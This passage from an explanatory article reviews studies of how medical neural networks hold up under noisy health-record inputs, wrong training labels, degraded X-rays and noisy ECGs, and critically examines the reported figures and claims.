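The constants d and a are the curve's lower and upper limits, b sets its steepness, and c is the noise level at which it rises fastest. The curve is nearly flat while the noise is small enough for the network to respond almost linearly. It then steepens as the errors compound, and levels off once the predictions reflect mostly noise. For the heart disease network, the nearly flat part ended at about σ = 0.16, where the bound was 18% above the clean error.

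With every numeric input disturbed, the heart disease network's bound at σ = 1 was 1.94 times its clean error. The breast cancer network's bound doubled at σ = 0.30 and, according to the fitted curve, reached about 5.2 times its clean error at σ = 1. Despite this larger relative increase, the breast cancer network's bound was still the lower of the two at σ = 1, because its clean error was only 0.020, compared with 0.106 for the heart disease network. Its bound was about 0.105, roughly the heart disease network's clean error. The heart disease network's bound was about 0.205, not far from the 0.25 error of a network with no information about the patient.

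The two networks also received different amounts of noise. At most 9 of the 28 heart disease inputs are numeric, while all 30 breast cancer inputs are. When each breast cancer value had only a 25% chance of being disturbed, the doubling point moved from 0.30 to 0.61. The heart disease test set also had fewer than 80 patients, so its curve could look different with another sample.

Levene and Harris then ranked the five networks. They rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 and gave each network an index equal to the average share of the noise range over which its curve lies below the others. The last column of the table comes from their fitted curves.

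| What the network predicts | Robustness index (1 is best) | σ at which the bound doubles | Bound at σ = 1, as a multiple of clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rate, from the year | 0.99 | 0.055 | 94 |
| Flu vaccination rate | 0.66 | 0.073 | 52 |
| Breast cancer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 5.2 |
| Heart disease | 0.28 | above 1 | 1.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.17 | 0.15 | 29 |

The top-ranked network has only one input, the calendar year, and its error doubles when that input is wrong by about half a year. It ranks first because its error is still far below its maximum of 242 times the clean error when σ reaches 1. The rescaling removes the height of the curves, so the index shows how late a network's error rises relative to its own maximum. The last two columns, together with the clean error, show how much accuracy a hospital would lose.

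### Wrong and late readings in intensive care

Neural networks for intensive care receive the same measurements repeatedly, which gives them more chance to average out a wrong one. In *Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records*, Sung, Hahn and colleagues (2021) trained long short-term memory (LSTM) networks on data from about 21,700 patients in Seoul to predict death, sepsis and acute kidney injury. LSTM networks read a series of measurements in order and carry information from one to the next. The networks used 19 inputs, including six vital signs and 11 laboratory tests.

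The researchers added random noise to two vital signs in up to 10% of the time series. When the noise was as large as the vital sign's whole range, the neural network's AUC for predicting death fell by 0.0004, compared with 0.073 for XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and 0.270 for logistic regression. The network's small drop is less surprising given that 17 of its 19 inputs were unchanged, as were at least 90% of the readings for the other two. The description of the experiment does not specify whether the simpler models received noise in an equally small share of their readings.

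Sung and colleagues also imitated late charting by deleting up to ten hours of readings for two vital signs and filling each gap with the last value before it. In patients from a second hospital, the average AUC hardly changed. The researchers had filled gaps in the training data the same way, so the network had already learned from old values, which may explain the result. The average is also a poor measure of how the network performs for the few patients whose blood pressure collapsed during the deleted hours, for whom the old value would be most misleading.

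Adding noise to all the data harms predictions much more. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities*, tested networks on MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and on eICU, which covers 208 American hospitals. Their network estimates how uncertain each type of data is and gives the more uncertain types less weight. The table compares its AUC for predicting death in MIMIC-IV with that of the best earlier network. The noise level is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to that of the data.

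| Noise level | Network that weighs uncertainty | Best earlier network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.923 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.893 | 0.869 |
| 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.801 |

The network ranks 7.7% of patient pairs wrongly at an AUC of 0.923, and 17.5% at a noise level of 0.3. The researchers write that their network's advantage grows with the noise, but in these figures it stays between 0.022 and 0.024. The new design therefore improved accuracy at every noise level but did not slow its decline as noise increased.

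The effect of missing data also depended on the type of error. Gong and colleagues' network kept an AUC of about 0.85 when half of the data were missing by chance, but it tolerated only 30% missing data when the probability of a gap depended on the missing information itself.

A network can also use a second source of information about the same patient. Ruan, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care*, built a network that reads free-text notes as well as the numbers and codes in the record. They corrupted 5% to 20% of the numbers and codes but left the notes unchanged. Their network lost accuracy more slowly than models that had no notes, but without the notes it lost accuracy about as fast as those models. The benefit was larger in a Singapore surgical database, where about 15% of the notes were missing, than in an older Boston intensive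 care database, where about 65% were. In a real hospital, the notes would help less if staff had copied the same wrong value into them.

A small loss of accuracy is also less impressive when the model was not very accurate to begin with. *Robust Estimation of Breast Cancer Incidence Risk* describes a test on 500,000 observations from an American breast screening database. The neural network had a higher AUC than logistic regression until about half the entries were missing or wrong. But with the original data the AUCs were 0.649 and 0.645, so neither model was much better than chance at identifying the women who would develop cancer.

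### Stable averages, changing patients

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions. If noise makes six correct predictions wrong and seven wrong ones correct, the number of correct predictions rises by only one, although 13 patients get a different prediction. Wang, Lu and Su (2020) counted these changes in *Impact of Medical Data Imprecision on Learning Results*. They used the records of 2,460 people with an overactive thyroid at a Shanghai hospital and held back 500 of them for testing. An LSTM network used six months of blood tests to predict the results two years later.

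For one patient, a 34-year-old woman, the network used her original results to predict a level of 0.353 for TSH, the hormone that controls the thyroid. This was just inside the normal range, which starts at 0.34. When the researchers moved each of her blood results up or down by 1%, the predicted TSH fell by 9% to 0.321, which is abnormally low and suggests that the disease will return. Her actual level two years later was 0.374. A 1% error is well within what laboratories accept, since the desirable limit for TSH is 9.65%.

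When the researchers shifted every input by 5%, the predictions for 13 of the 500 patients changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy did not fall clearly until the shift exceeded 10%. The 13 exclude patients whose predictions changed from one wrong category to another, such as from low to high.

Adding imprecise copies of the records to the training data improved overall accuracy, but a 5% shift then changed the predictions for 19 patients instead of 13. Wang, Lin and Su (2021), in *Predicting Disease Progress with Imprecise Lab Test Results*, used the same patients but introduced the imprecision gradually. They trained the network on the original values first, then on copies with errors of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. The network's accuracy then fell more slowly as they added imprecision to the test data, and its predictions stayed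 closer to the true values. They did not repeat the count of patients whose predictions changed, so it is unclear whether the gradual method would have reduced that number.

The method used to fill gaps can also change which patients a model flags. In *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) trained an XGBoost model on intensive care records with 72% of the values missing. They filled the gaps in nine ways, including with averages, the previous recorded value and values generated by neural networks. For each version, they listed the 10% of the 12,101 test patients with the highest predicted risk of sepsis.

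They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of patients on both divided by the number on at least one. Among the eight methods that estimate a plausible value, 22 of the 28 pairs had no significant difference in AUC, but the overlap between their lists ranged from only 0.52 to 0.75. At an overlap of 0.52, about a third of the patients on one list are absent from the other. Carrying the last value forward gave the highest AUC of the nine methods, and its list overlapped with the others by only 0.40 to 0.45, so about four in ten of its patients were absent from any given other list.

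The AUC does not reflect these differences because it depends only on how patients with sepsis rank against patients without it. If two patients without sepsis swap places in the ranking, the AUC stays the same, but one may move onto the alert list and the other off it. Roughly seven in ten of the flagged patients in this test did not have sepsis, so many of the differences were in who received a false alarm, which still determines whom a doctor visits.

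*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) reports a test in which researchers trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer, varying the training sample, the modelling choices, and the population and measurement procedures. They applied all the models to the same 100 patients. Risk estimates for the same patient differed widely, even between models that performed well on average. Larger training samples reduced the variation from sampling, but not the variation from measurement and modelling.

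### Altered diagnosis codes

For comparison, a dementia study by Khademi and colleagues tested three methods, none of them a neural network. The researchers altered 5% to 30% of the diagnosis codes in records from All of Us, an American research database, in three ways. They flipped entries at random, flipped them only in patients with many other diagnoses, or changed only absent codes to present.

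Accuracy and AUC fell in every version. With random flips, the largest coefficient in the logistic regression dropped from 0.98 to 0.37 at 5% noise, 0.10 at 10% and 0.02 at 15%. The diagnosis group that had ranked fifth became the strongest predictor at 5% noise because its coefficient fell much less than the four above it. A researcher looking for the causes of dementia in the noisy data would have singled out the wrong diagnoses.

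Because the three methods declined in similar ways, Khademi and colleagues conclude that the cause is the variability of the data, not the brittleness of the models. They are partly right, since random flips destroy information that no method can recover. But they fitted each model to the noisy data, so the models could adjust to the noise. They did not test a model trained on clean records and then applied to noisy ones, where brittleness would show. In the Seoul experiment, by contrast, the models differed greatly, with losses of AUC between 0.0004 and 0.270.

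Missing codes distort coefficients far less than false diagnoses do, and none of the three types of alteration consisted only of missing codes. The fall from 0.98 to 0.37 is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of a 5% rate of forgotten codes.

### How a network learns from wrong labels

Label noise affects a network in a different way, because training treats the recorded outcome as the right answer. Suppose that a share m of sick patients have a label of "healthy" and a share f of healthy patients have a label of "sick". If a patient's true risk is p, the risk that matches the records is:

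q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If a COVID-19 test misses 20% of infections and gives no false positives, the probability of a positive label is 0.8 times the patient's true risk. A network trained on a very large number of these labels will predict 40% for patients whose true risk is 50%, and 8% for those at 10%. Its predictions are all too low but in the right order, so its AUC is unaffected. The order is preserved whenever the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to less than 1 and are the same for every patient. This is the main theoretical reason to expect networks to tolerate wrong labels.

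Real error rates are rarely the same for every patient. Suppose the test misses 40% of infections in people who come to hospital early in their illness, but only 10% in people who come late. An early patient with a true risk of 50% then gets a prediction of 30%, while a late patient with a true risk of 40% gets 36%. The network wrongly ranks the late patient as higher risk, and more data with the same fault will not correct this.

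The argument also assumes that the network learns only the average outcome of similar patients, but a large network with limited data can memorise individual labels. Suppose ten nearly identical patients all have a disease, but one is labelled "healthy". If the network predicts a 90% risk for all of them, the penalty is 2.30 for the mislabelled patient and about 0.11 for each of the others, so he accounts for 71% of the total penalty. With further training, the network reduces his penalty by using some detail that distinguishes him, such as a slightly high sodium level. It then wrongly predicts a low risk for new patients who share that detail.

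Early in training, a network learns the patterns that many patients share, because these patterns repeatedly move its weights in the same direction. It memorises the exceptions later. Several remedies rely on this delay and treat a patient whose penalty is still high early in training as probably mislabelled. However, a correctly labelled patient with a rare form of the disease also has a high penalty at that stage.

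### Altered labels on chest X-rays

*Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (2020) compares datasets that started with clean labels and noisy labels. The researchers trained the same type of network to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays in three collections of 15,783 images each. One collection came from two South Korean hospitals, and a radiologist had confirmed every label in it against a CT scan. The other two came from large American public datasets, NIH and CheXpert, where software had extracted the labels from written reports. The researchers then reversed 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% or 32% of the training labels.

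With the Korean images, the AUC fell by 0.097 when 2% of the labels were wrong and by 0.197 when 16% were wrong. With the public images, the AUC did not change significantly when 16% of the labels were wrong. At 32%, it fell by 0.111 for the NIH images and 0.028 for the CheXpert images.

The researchers attribute this apparent robustness to errors already in the public labels. Three physicians who re-read 100 images from each dataset agreed with 65% to 84% of the NIH labels and 61% to 77% of the CheXpert labels. A radiologist agreed with about two-thirds of the NIH labels and four-fifths of the CheXpert labels. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, reversing another 2% changes little, and some reversals correct a mistake. The networks trained on public images also started with a lower AUC, which therefore had less room to fall.

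The exact size of the effect is doubtful. The researchers trained one network for each noise level, for only 20 passes through the data, and chance differences between training runs may be large. On the Korean images, performance fell less at 32% noise than at 16%, which noise alone should not cause. For CheXpert, they report a drop of 0.048 as insignificant and a smaller drop of 0.028 as highly significant. The contrast between clean and noisy starting points is more convincing than the claim that 2% wrong labels lower AUC by a tenth of a point.

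Errors in the test labels also distort measured performance. Suppose a perfect model ranks 50 sick patients above 50 healthy ones, but ten of the sick patients are mislabeled "healthy". Its measured AUC is then only about 0.92 instead of 1, because it appears to give ten healthy people a high risk. Such errors can hide the difference between a good model and a worse one.

### Random and systematic errors in outlines

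Some labels are outlines drawn on scans. Before radiotherapy to the head or neck, for example, a doctor outlines the parotid glands, which produce saliva, on a CT scan so that the treatment can spare them. Strijbis, Gurney-Champion and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of annotation imperfections and auto-curation...*, trained networks to draw these outlines. They started with 180 high-quality outlines and corrupted from 0% to 100% of the training examples, in steps of 5%. In one series the errors were random, so an outline could grow or shrink in any direction. In the other, every corrupted outline extended a centimetre too far towards the side of the head.

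Random errors did more harm when fewer than half of the outlines were wrong. When more than half were wrong, systematic errors did more harm, and the networks reproduced them. If most outlines extend too far to the side, a network fits the training data best by making the same error. Random errors go in different directions, so they do not form a consistent pattern, however many there are.

The researchers also tested a remedy that uses the delay in memorisation. They trained a network for a quarter of the usual time, removed the examples it matched worst, and trained a new network from scratch on the rest. With 30% of the outlines corrupted, this removed a median of 97% of the bad outlines when the errors were systematic and 100% when they were random. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines and is 1 when they match exactly, rose from 0.872 to about 0.884. The researchers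 could not detect this gain when they checked the result against outlines with the usual errors.

Removing the worst-matching 20% of ordinary clinical outlines raised the Dice score on an outside dataset from 0.861 to 0.873. Strijbis and colleagues reviewed 50 of the removed outlines and found ten acceptable. The method therefore discards some good examples, perhaps of unusual anatomy. It also needs most of the outlines it learns from to be correct, so it can't detect a mistake that every doctor in a department makes.

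### Remedies in health records

Yang and colleagues tested three remedies on their COVID-19 network. They relabelled 10% to 40% of the infected training patients as uninfected, and always relabelled 0.5% of the uninfected ones as infected. This imitates the errors of PCR tests, which miss many infections but rarely give false positives.

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less certain values, such as 0.9 and 0.1, so the network gains less from fitting any one label exactly. Mix-up trains on blends of two patients. A blend of 70% of an infected patient's values and 30% of an uninfected patient's has a label of 0.7. Neighbour consistency adds a penalty when the network's prediction for a patient differs from its predictions for similar patients, whatever their labels. In the experiments, this penalty worked best when it used about ten neighbours and began after about 30 passes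 of ordinary training, once the network had learned which patients resemble each other.

Label smoothing worked worst, probably because it weakens the correct labels along with the wrong ones. Mix-up and neighbour consistency worked about equally well, but the researchers preferred neighbour consistency because mix-up trains on synthetic patients. The table shows results for the hospital trust that supplied the training data.

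| Infected patients relabelled | Method | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 0.884 | 84% | 72% |
| None | Neighbour consistency | 0.894 | 81% | 83% |
| 40% | Ordinary training | 0.856 | 87% | 55% |
| 40% | Neighbour consistency | 0.884 | 87% | 64% |

With ordinary training, the AUC fell by only 0.028. But 7,195 of the 7,580 test visits were without COVID-19, and false alarms among these rose from about 2,000 to 3,250. Part of that rise came from a threshold that happened to give slightly higher sensitivity. At the same sensitivity of 87%, neighbour consistency reduced false alarms from 3,250 to about 2,580. It kept the AUC almost level, but specificity was still much lower than with clean labels. When 10% of the labels were changed, neighbour consistency gave no benefit in this trust, with an AUC of 0.885 compared with 0.890 for ordinary training.

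Remedies that work on artificial errors do not always work on real ones. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods on seven sets of medical images. In four sets they added wrong labels, either at random or by favouring those to which a trained network gave the highest probability for each image. The other three sets already contained mistakes made by the people or software that labelled them. The methods lost much of their accuracy when the noise was heavy or real. Methods that select probably correct labels also did worse when some diseases were rare. Many of these methods require an estimate of the share of wrong labels in advance, which a hospital seldom has.

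### What added errors leave out

The supposedly clean data in all these experiments already contain errors, so an experiment that adds 5% noise measures the effect of adding it to an unknown amount already there. This can be misleading, as with the chest X-rays, where the noisiest collections appeared the most robust. Yang and colleagues suspect that their own data also contained errors from the start, because neighbour consistency raised the AUC slightly even before they altered any labels.

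The errors that researchers add also tend to be independent of the patient. The false temperatures of 36.0 °C in Oxford's hospitals did depend on the patient, and they mostly hid fevers. Random noise raises about as many temperatures as it lowers, so a network could pass a test with random noise and still miss the feverish patients whose temperature nobody took.

Even the correct error rate would not be enough to predict how much the errors distort a study's results. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) examines software that extracts facts from medical records for use in Cox regression, a standard method for analysing survival. It proves that two extraction programs can find the same share of true facts and make the same share of false claims, yet distort the survival results by different amounts. The distortion depends on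 which patients the errors affect and how the errors relate to the other variables.

Researchers can measure how many predictions change because of real staff errors only if they know both the recorded value and the correct one for the same patients. The Stanford comparison of nurses' charts with bedside monitors provides such pairs. Researchers could run a network once on the charted values and once on the monitor values, then count the predictions that differ.

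## Experiments that degrade scans and heart tracings

A patient who moves during an X-ray changes thousands of pixels at once, whereas a typing error usually changes one value in the patient's record. Researchers measure the effect of image faults by degrading a trained network's test images in graded steps and comparing its accuracy at each step with its accuracy on the clean images. They mostly use blur, random sensor noise, file compression, motion and changes in brightness. They choose how strong each step is, so a large loss of accuracy matters to a hospital only if its own images get that bad.

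### Scaphoid fractures

The scaphoid is a small bone in the wrist, and a fracture in it can appear on an X-ray as only a faint line. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a network that detects these fractures. A separate program locates the bone, and the network then classifies a 240-by-240-pixel image of it as fractured or normal. The network uses a standard image design called EfficientNetB1. The researchers adapted an earlier version of it to 5,286 X-rays from a Taiwanese hospital group and tested it on 640 others, 295 of which showed a fracture. It classified 92.0% of the clean images correctly.

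They then degraded the 640 test images in several ways.

| Disturbance | Grades | Accuracy (%), mildest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Width 0.5 to 3, in steps of 0.5 | 90.3, 84.2, 80.8, 76.3, 72.5, 72.0 |
| Grey noise | 1 to 6 grey levels out of 255 | 91.1, 89.1, 86.9, 84.2, 81.7, 77.3 |
| Coloured noise | 1 to 6 levels out of 255 | 91.6, 90.9, 89.7, 88.9, 85.5, 82.2 |
| JPEG compression | Strength 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 91.4, 89.2, 86.9, 86.1, 76.6 |
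| Contrast enhancement | Strength 1 to 5 | 88.8, 82.5, 79.5, 78.1, 77.0 |
| Shrinking the whole X-ray | From 1,400 to 400 pixels wide, in steps of 200 | 89.4, 88.0, 86.7, 85.2, 81.7, 71.9 |

Shrinking the X-ray to 400 pixels gave the lowest accuracy, but Lin and colleagues single out blur because it lowers accuracy more than other disturbances that change the pixels by the same amount. The strongest blur and grey noise of 5 both changed a typical pixel by about 5 grey levels, but accuracy was 72.0% with the blur and 81.7% with the noise. The strongest contrast enhancement changed a typical pixel by about 42 levels, and accuracy was still 77.0%. Blur removes sharp edges such as fracture lines, whereas random noise mostly changes the image in ways that have little effect on the network's output.

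The disturbances also produced different kinds of error. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Test images | Fractures missed, of 295 | False alarms, of 345 normal wrists |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26 | 25 |
| Strongest blur | 47 | 132 |
| Strongest grey noise | 35 | 110 |
| JPEG compression, strength 70 | 54 | 35 |
| JPEG compression, strength 90 | 26 | 124 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 136 | 11 |
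| Shrunk to 400 pixels | 25 | 155 |

Lin and colleagues are generous in calling the network clinically robust on the grounds that it still detects most fractures in badly degraded images. With the strongest blur, it also classifies 38% of normal wrists as fractured, so a positive result is much weaker evidence of a fracture than before. It would be weaker still in a clinic where fewer than 46% of patients have a fracture.

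Contrast enhancement had the opposite effect. Some viewing software applies it to help people read X-rays, so a radiologist could see a clearer picture while the network misses nearly half of the fractures. Compression needs more caution than the researchers advise. When they compressed files by 70%, they measured an accuracy of 86.1% and twice as many missed fractures as on clean images, yet they write that hospitals could compress files that much and keep an accuracy of 90%.

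The most realistic tests used screenshots, which doctors sometimes share when they cannot get the original file quickly. Accuracy was 86.3% for a full-screen capture, 82.8% for a smaller one from the same viewer, and 78.1% for a capture 600 pixels wide from another program. Lin and colleagues suggest zooming in on the wrist before taking the screenshot, since the network needs only the scaphoid. Using another standard method to convert the original files to ordinary images changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. The few predictions that changed were mostly for patients whose scores had been nearly even between "fracture" and "normal".

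Across 18,560 degraded images, accuracy fell in a nearly straight line as image quality fell. A hospital can't use this relationship directly to decide which X-rays to trust, because both quality measures compare a degraded image with its clean original, which doesn't exist when a patient has moved.

### Chest X-rays and the choice of network

Lin and colleagues tested only one design. *Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* (Oh, Kim and Ryu, 2024) compared six designs on chest X-rays from CheXpert, using 16 disturbances at five grades. Two were convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small groups of neighbouring pixels. Two were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how they relate to each other. The other two combined both approaches. On clean images, all six had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88. Averaged over all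 the disturbances and grades, their AUCs were between 0.78 and 0.81.

Oh and colleagues regard grades 1 and 2 as typical of real X-rays and grades 3 to 5 as extreme. The table shows how much AUC each type of network lost.

| Type of network | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.157 |
| Vision transformer | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.090 | 0.133 |
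| Combined | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.157 |

At the realistic grades, no type lost more than 0.04, and the types differed by at most 0.006. Most of the fall to around 0.80 therefore comes from images that hospitals seldom produce. However, Oh and colleagues note that the extreme grades can occur in very fat or very thin patients. Those patients would get less accurate predictions every time.

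The loss also varied with the diagnosis. Fluid in the lungs and fluid around them were harder to detect after degradation than the other three conditions, which included an enlarged heart. Oh and colleagues attribute this to how much each diagnosis depends on texture. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately for each disease.

### Medical images of many kinds

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) matches its disturbances to the type of image, because a brightness change that is common in skin photographs may never occur in an ultrasound scan. The test covers 12 image collections and includes air bubbles on microscope slides, dark corners in skin photographs and the grainy speckle of ultrasound. It measures balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each diagnosis so that common diagnoses don't dominate.

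| Network | Clean images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |

The four networks below the vision transformer are all convolutional. Losses ranged from 7 to 20 points, so the choice of network matters a great deal here. Accuracy on clean images would have been a poor guide to that choice, since VGG16 was the most accurate on them but lost twice as much as the transformer. Like the CheXpert averages, these figures mix mild and severe grades, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary hospital images.

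More recent systems often start from a foundation model, which developers train on a very large collection and then adapt to particular tasks. Hossain and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *BioFuse*, combined the outputs of several medical foundation models and chose the best combination for each of the 12 collections. On clean images, the combined system had the highest AUC in five collections. On degraded images, its error averaged 1.64 times that of AlexNet, a much older and simpler network, and ranged from 0.52 times for slides of bowel tissue to 3.35 times for one set of abdominal CT scans. The vision transformer in the table averaged 0.76 times AlexNet's error.

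Hossain and Harris-Birtill suggest that a disturbance affects each foundation model differently, so their outputs begin to conflict. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the two systems were also trained differently. Training adjusted all the vision transformer's weights for each dataset, while the combined system kept its foundation models unchanged and only a set of decision trees was trained on their outputs.

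They also report how much the error rose when the images were bad:

relative loss = increase in the model's error / increase in AlexNet's error

The average over the 12 collections was 2.07, but this includes a value of −6.21 for pneumonia X-rays. They interpret the negative value as a smaller loss than AlexNet's, but a smaller loss would give a positive number below 1. A negative ratio means one of the two models did better on degraded images than on clean ones, though the ratio doesn't show which. Without the pneumonia value, the average is 2.8.

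Adapting a foundation model can make it much more or less robust. In *MoPET* (2026), foundation models lost a median of about 8 points of accuracy on the same type of test, but the loss ranged from 4.5 to 29.9 points depending on the model and the method of adaptation. One of the most robust methods was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But in *MedFM-Robust* (2026), Cui, Huang and colleagues found that LoRA was the least robust of their methods when models had to outline organs and tumours. Its outlines lost nearly twice as much overlap with the correct ones as those of fully retrained models. A hospital cannot assume that a method robust for one task will be robust for another.

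Cui and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about scans. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that Google has since replaced, had the highest accuracy on clean images (67.0%) but lost 36.1 points on degraded ones. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 3.1 points, but its accuracy at marking where something was in the image fell from 65.4% to 22.3%. Caption scores barely changed, but they were based on the words and phrases each caption shared with a reference caption. This measure can miss serious errors, because a caption that wrongly adds "no" before "fracture" still shares most of its words with the correct one.

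### Why results differ, and why noise sometimes appears to help

A disturbance does most harm when it removes the detail that a diagnosis depends on. An enlarged heart is still visible in a blurred X-ray, but a hairline fracture may disappear. The harm also depends on the type of scan. In Cui and colleagues' tests, outlines on brain MRI scans degraded least and those on images from inside the bowel degraded most, probably because conditions inside an MRI scanner vary less. Nine of the 15 most damaging disturbances were specific to a type of scan, such as light reflections in endoscopy, so a test with only ordinary blur and noise can make a model look safer than it is.

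The ranking of disturbances also depends on their strength. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) reports that random noise did more harm than blur when networks matched chest X-rays to written reports, the reverse of the scaphoid result. The strongest noise in the scaphoid test was only about 2% of the brightness range, and stronger noise might have changed the ranking.

Networks occasionally score better on degraded data. Random noise contains no information about the patient, so any gain must come from chance or from the noise offsetting a weakness in the network. In the scaphoid study, moderate blur raised the number of fractures found from 269 to 273, but only because the network called more wrists fractured, which also raised false alarms from 25 to 101. *MedProbCLIP* dismisses the higher scores of some networks under blur as spurious. A network in *From one to twelve* (2026) reconstructs a 12-lead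 ECG from a single lead. Its output correlated slightly better with the real recording when the input had a mild drift (0.705) than when it was clean (0.673).

Removing part of an image can help people too. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) showed 34 radiologists breast X-rays with the broad variations in brightness filtered out. Two of the four filter strengths improved the radiologists' performance on X-rays taken two to three years before a cancer became visible. The other two lowered overall performance. The helpful strengths were not next to each other on the scale, so chance may explain part of the gain.

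### Training on degraded images

Deliberately degrading the training data, which developers call augmentation, can also prepare a network for bad images. Di Salvo and colleagues tried this with a small convolutional network whose AUC on degraded images averaged 0.841. General-purpose changes to colour, contrast and sharpness raised that average by 0.039, while training with disturbances matched to each type of image raised it by 0.092.

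Much of that advantage came from training on the same disturbances used in the test. When the researchers trained on some categories, such as blur and noise, and tested on another, the gain was only 0.040, about the same as with the general-purpose changes. Augmentation is therefore most useful against faults that developers expect.

### Noise on heart tracings

Several faults can distort an ECG. Breathing makes the whole tracing drift slowly up and down, muscle activity adds fast jitter, and a moving electrode can produce bumps that look like heartbeats. Researchers express the strength of this noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

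ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power of the heart signal / power of the noise)

At 20 dB the heart signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has ten times, and at 0 dB the two have equal power.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Deep Learning to Electrocardiogram Noise* (2021), Venton and Aston filtered 2,678 ECGs to remove as much noise as possible, then added two kinds of noise. Other researchers had recorded the first kind from people moving about. The second was the noise filtered out of the hospital ECGs, which they made stronger. They added enough noise to produce signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 15 dB, 5 to 10 dB and 0 to 5 dB. The original hospital recordings averaged 18.5 dB (standard deviation 6.1), so ECGs in the lowest range were far noisier than a typical hospital ECG.

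Venton and Aston scored the networks with F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect network. When a network trained on clean ECGs was tested on tracings with movement noise, its F1 fell by about 0.3 between the cleanest and noisiest tracings, to near 0.5. With hospital noise, it fell by only about 0.1. They suspect that some hospital noise had survived the filtering, so the "clean" network had already learned from it.

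Training a network on the noisiest tracings made it much less sensitive to noise, but only to noise of the same kind. A network trained on ECGs with hospital noise performed about as badly on ECGs with movement noise as one trained on clean ECGs, and it became less accurate on clean tracings. The best result came from training and testing on clean ECGs. However, filtering the noise out of every new ECG is not safe, because a filter can alter the ST segment, which doctors check for signs of a poor blood supply to the heart.

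Later work suggests that noisy training need not reduce accuracy on clean tracings. In *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography* (2023), researchers used 385,601 ECGs to train two networks to detect a weakly pumping heart, one normally and one with artificial noise in four frequency ranges. Both had an AUC of 0.90 on standard ECGs. With heavy noise from a portable device, the ordinary network's AUC fell to 0.72 and the noise-trained network's to 0.87. This is better evidence than a test on the same artificial noise used in training, because the test noise came from a real device.

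Slow drift seems to be the easiest fault to tolerate. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* (2025) leaves it out on the grounds that it does not change the shape of a heartbeat. Drift had almost no effect on the heartbeat classifier in *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), even at 6 dB. Random noise made little difference down to 12 dB, but at 6 dB the classifier did somewhat worse, mostly on abnormal beats from the heart's lower chambers and on rare beat types. Performance also fell most on rare diagnoses in *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network* (2026), which simulated the muscle and movement noise of a wearable device. At 0 dB, the F1 score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, fell from 0.857 to 0.795.

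Some developers give the network a separate measure of movement. The system in *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) combines the ECG with readings from a motion sensor, but the ECGs used to train it had no such readings. The researchers calculated artificial ones from the amount of noise they had added to the ECGs. These tracked the noise far more reliably than a sensor on a patient's chest would.

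Cleaner signals may not improve care. The review *From wrist to heart* (2026) describes a noise-removal network that raised the share of heartbeats detected in armband recordings from 61% to 92%. It adds that most such studies measure only the signal, so it is unclear whether the cleaning reduces false alerts or changes treatment.

### Whether people fail on the same images

A radiologist can catch a network's error on a blurred scan only if the radiologist can still make the diagnosis from that scan. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, using 720 breast X-ray examinations, ten radiologists and two network designs. They used the original images and versions at eight strengths of blur. Each radiologist saw each examination once, at a random strength, so that nobody could remember a sharper version.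 The networks saw every examination at every strength. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the radiologists' decisions for the combinations of examination and blur strength they had not seen.

Whether blur affected radiologists and networks alike depended on the type of cancer. Some cancers appear as microcalcifications, tiny white specks of calcium, and blur made these harder for both to recognise. Others appear as larger changes in the soft tissue. Blur made the networks worse at recognising these but had almost no effect on the radiologists. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types, the difference between people and networks disappeared, so a study reporting only the overall result would have missed it.

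After retraining on blurred images, the networks separated cancers from other cases about as well as they had on sharp images for soft tissue changes. For the specks, much of the loss in performance remained, which suggests that blur had destroyed information no reader could recover.

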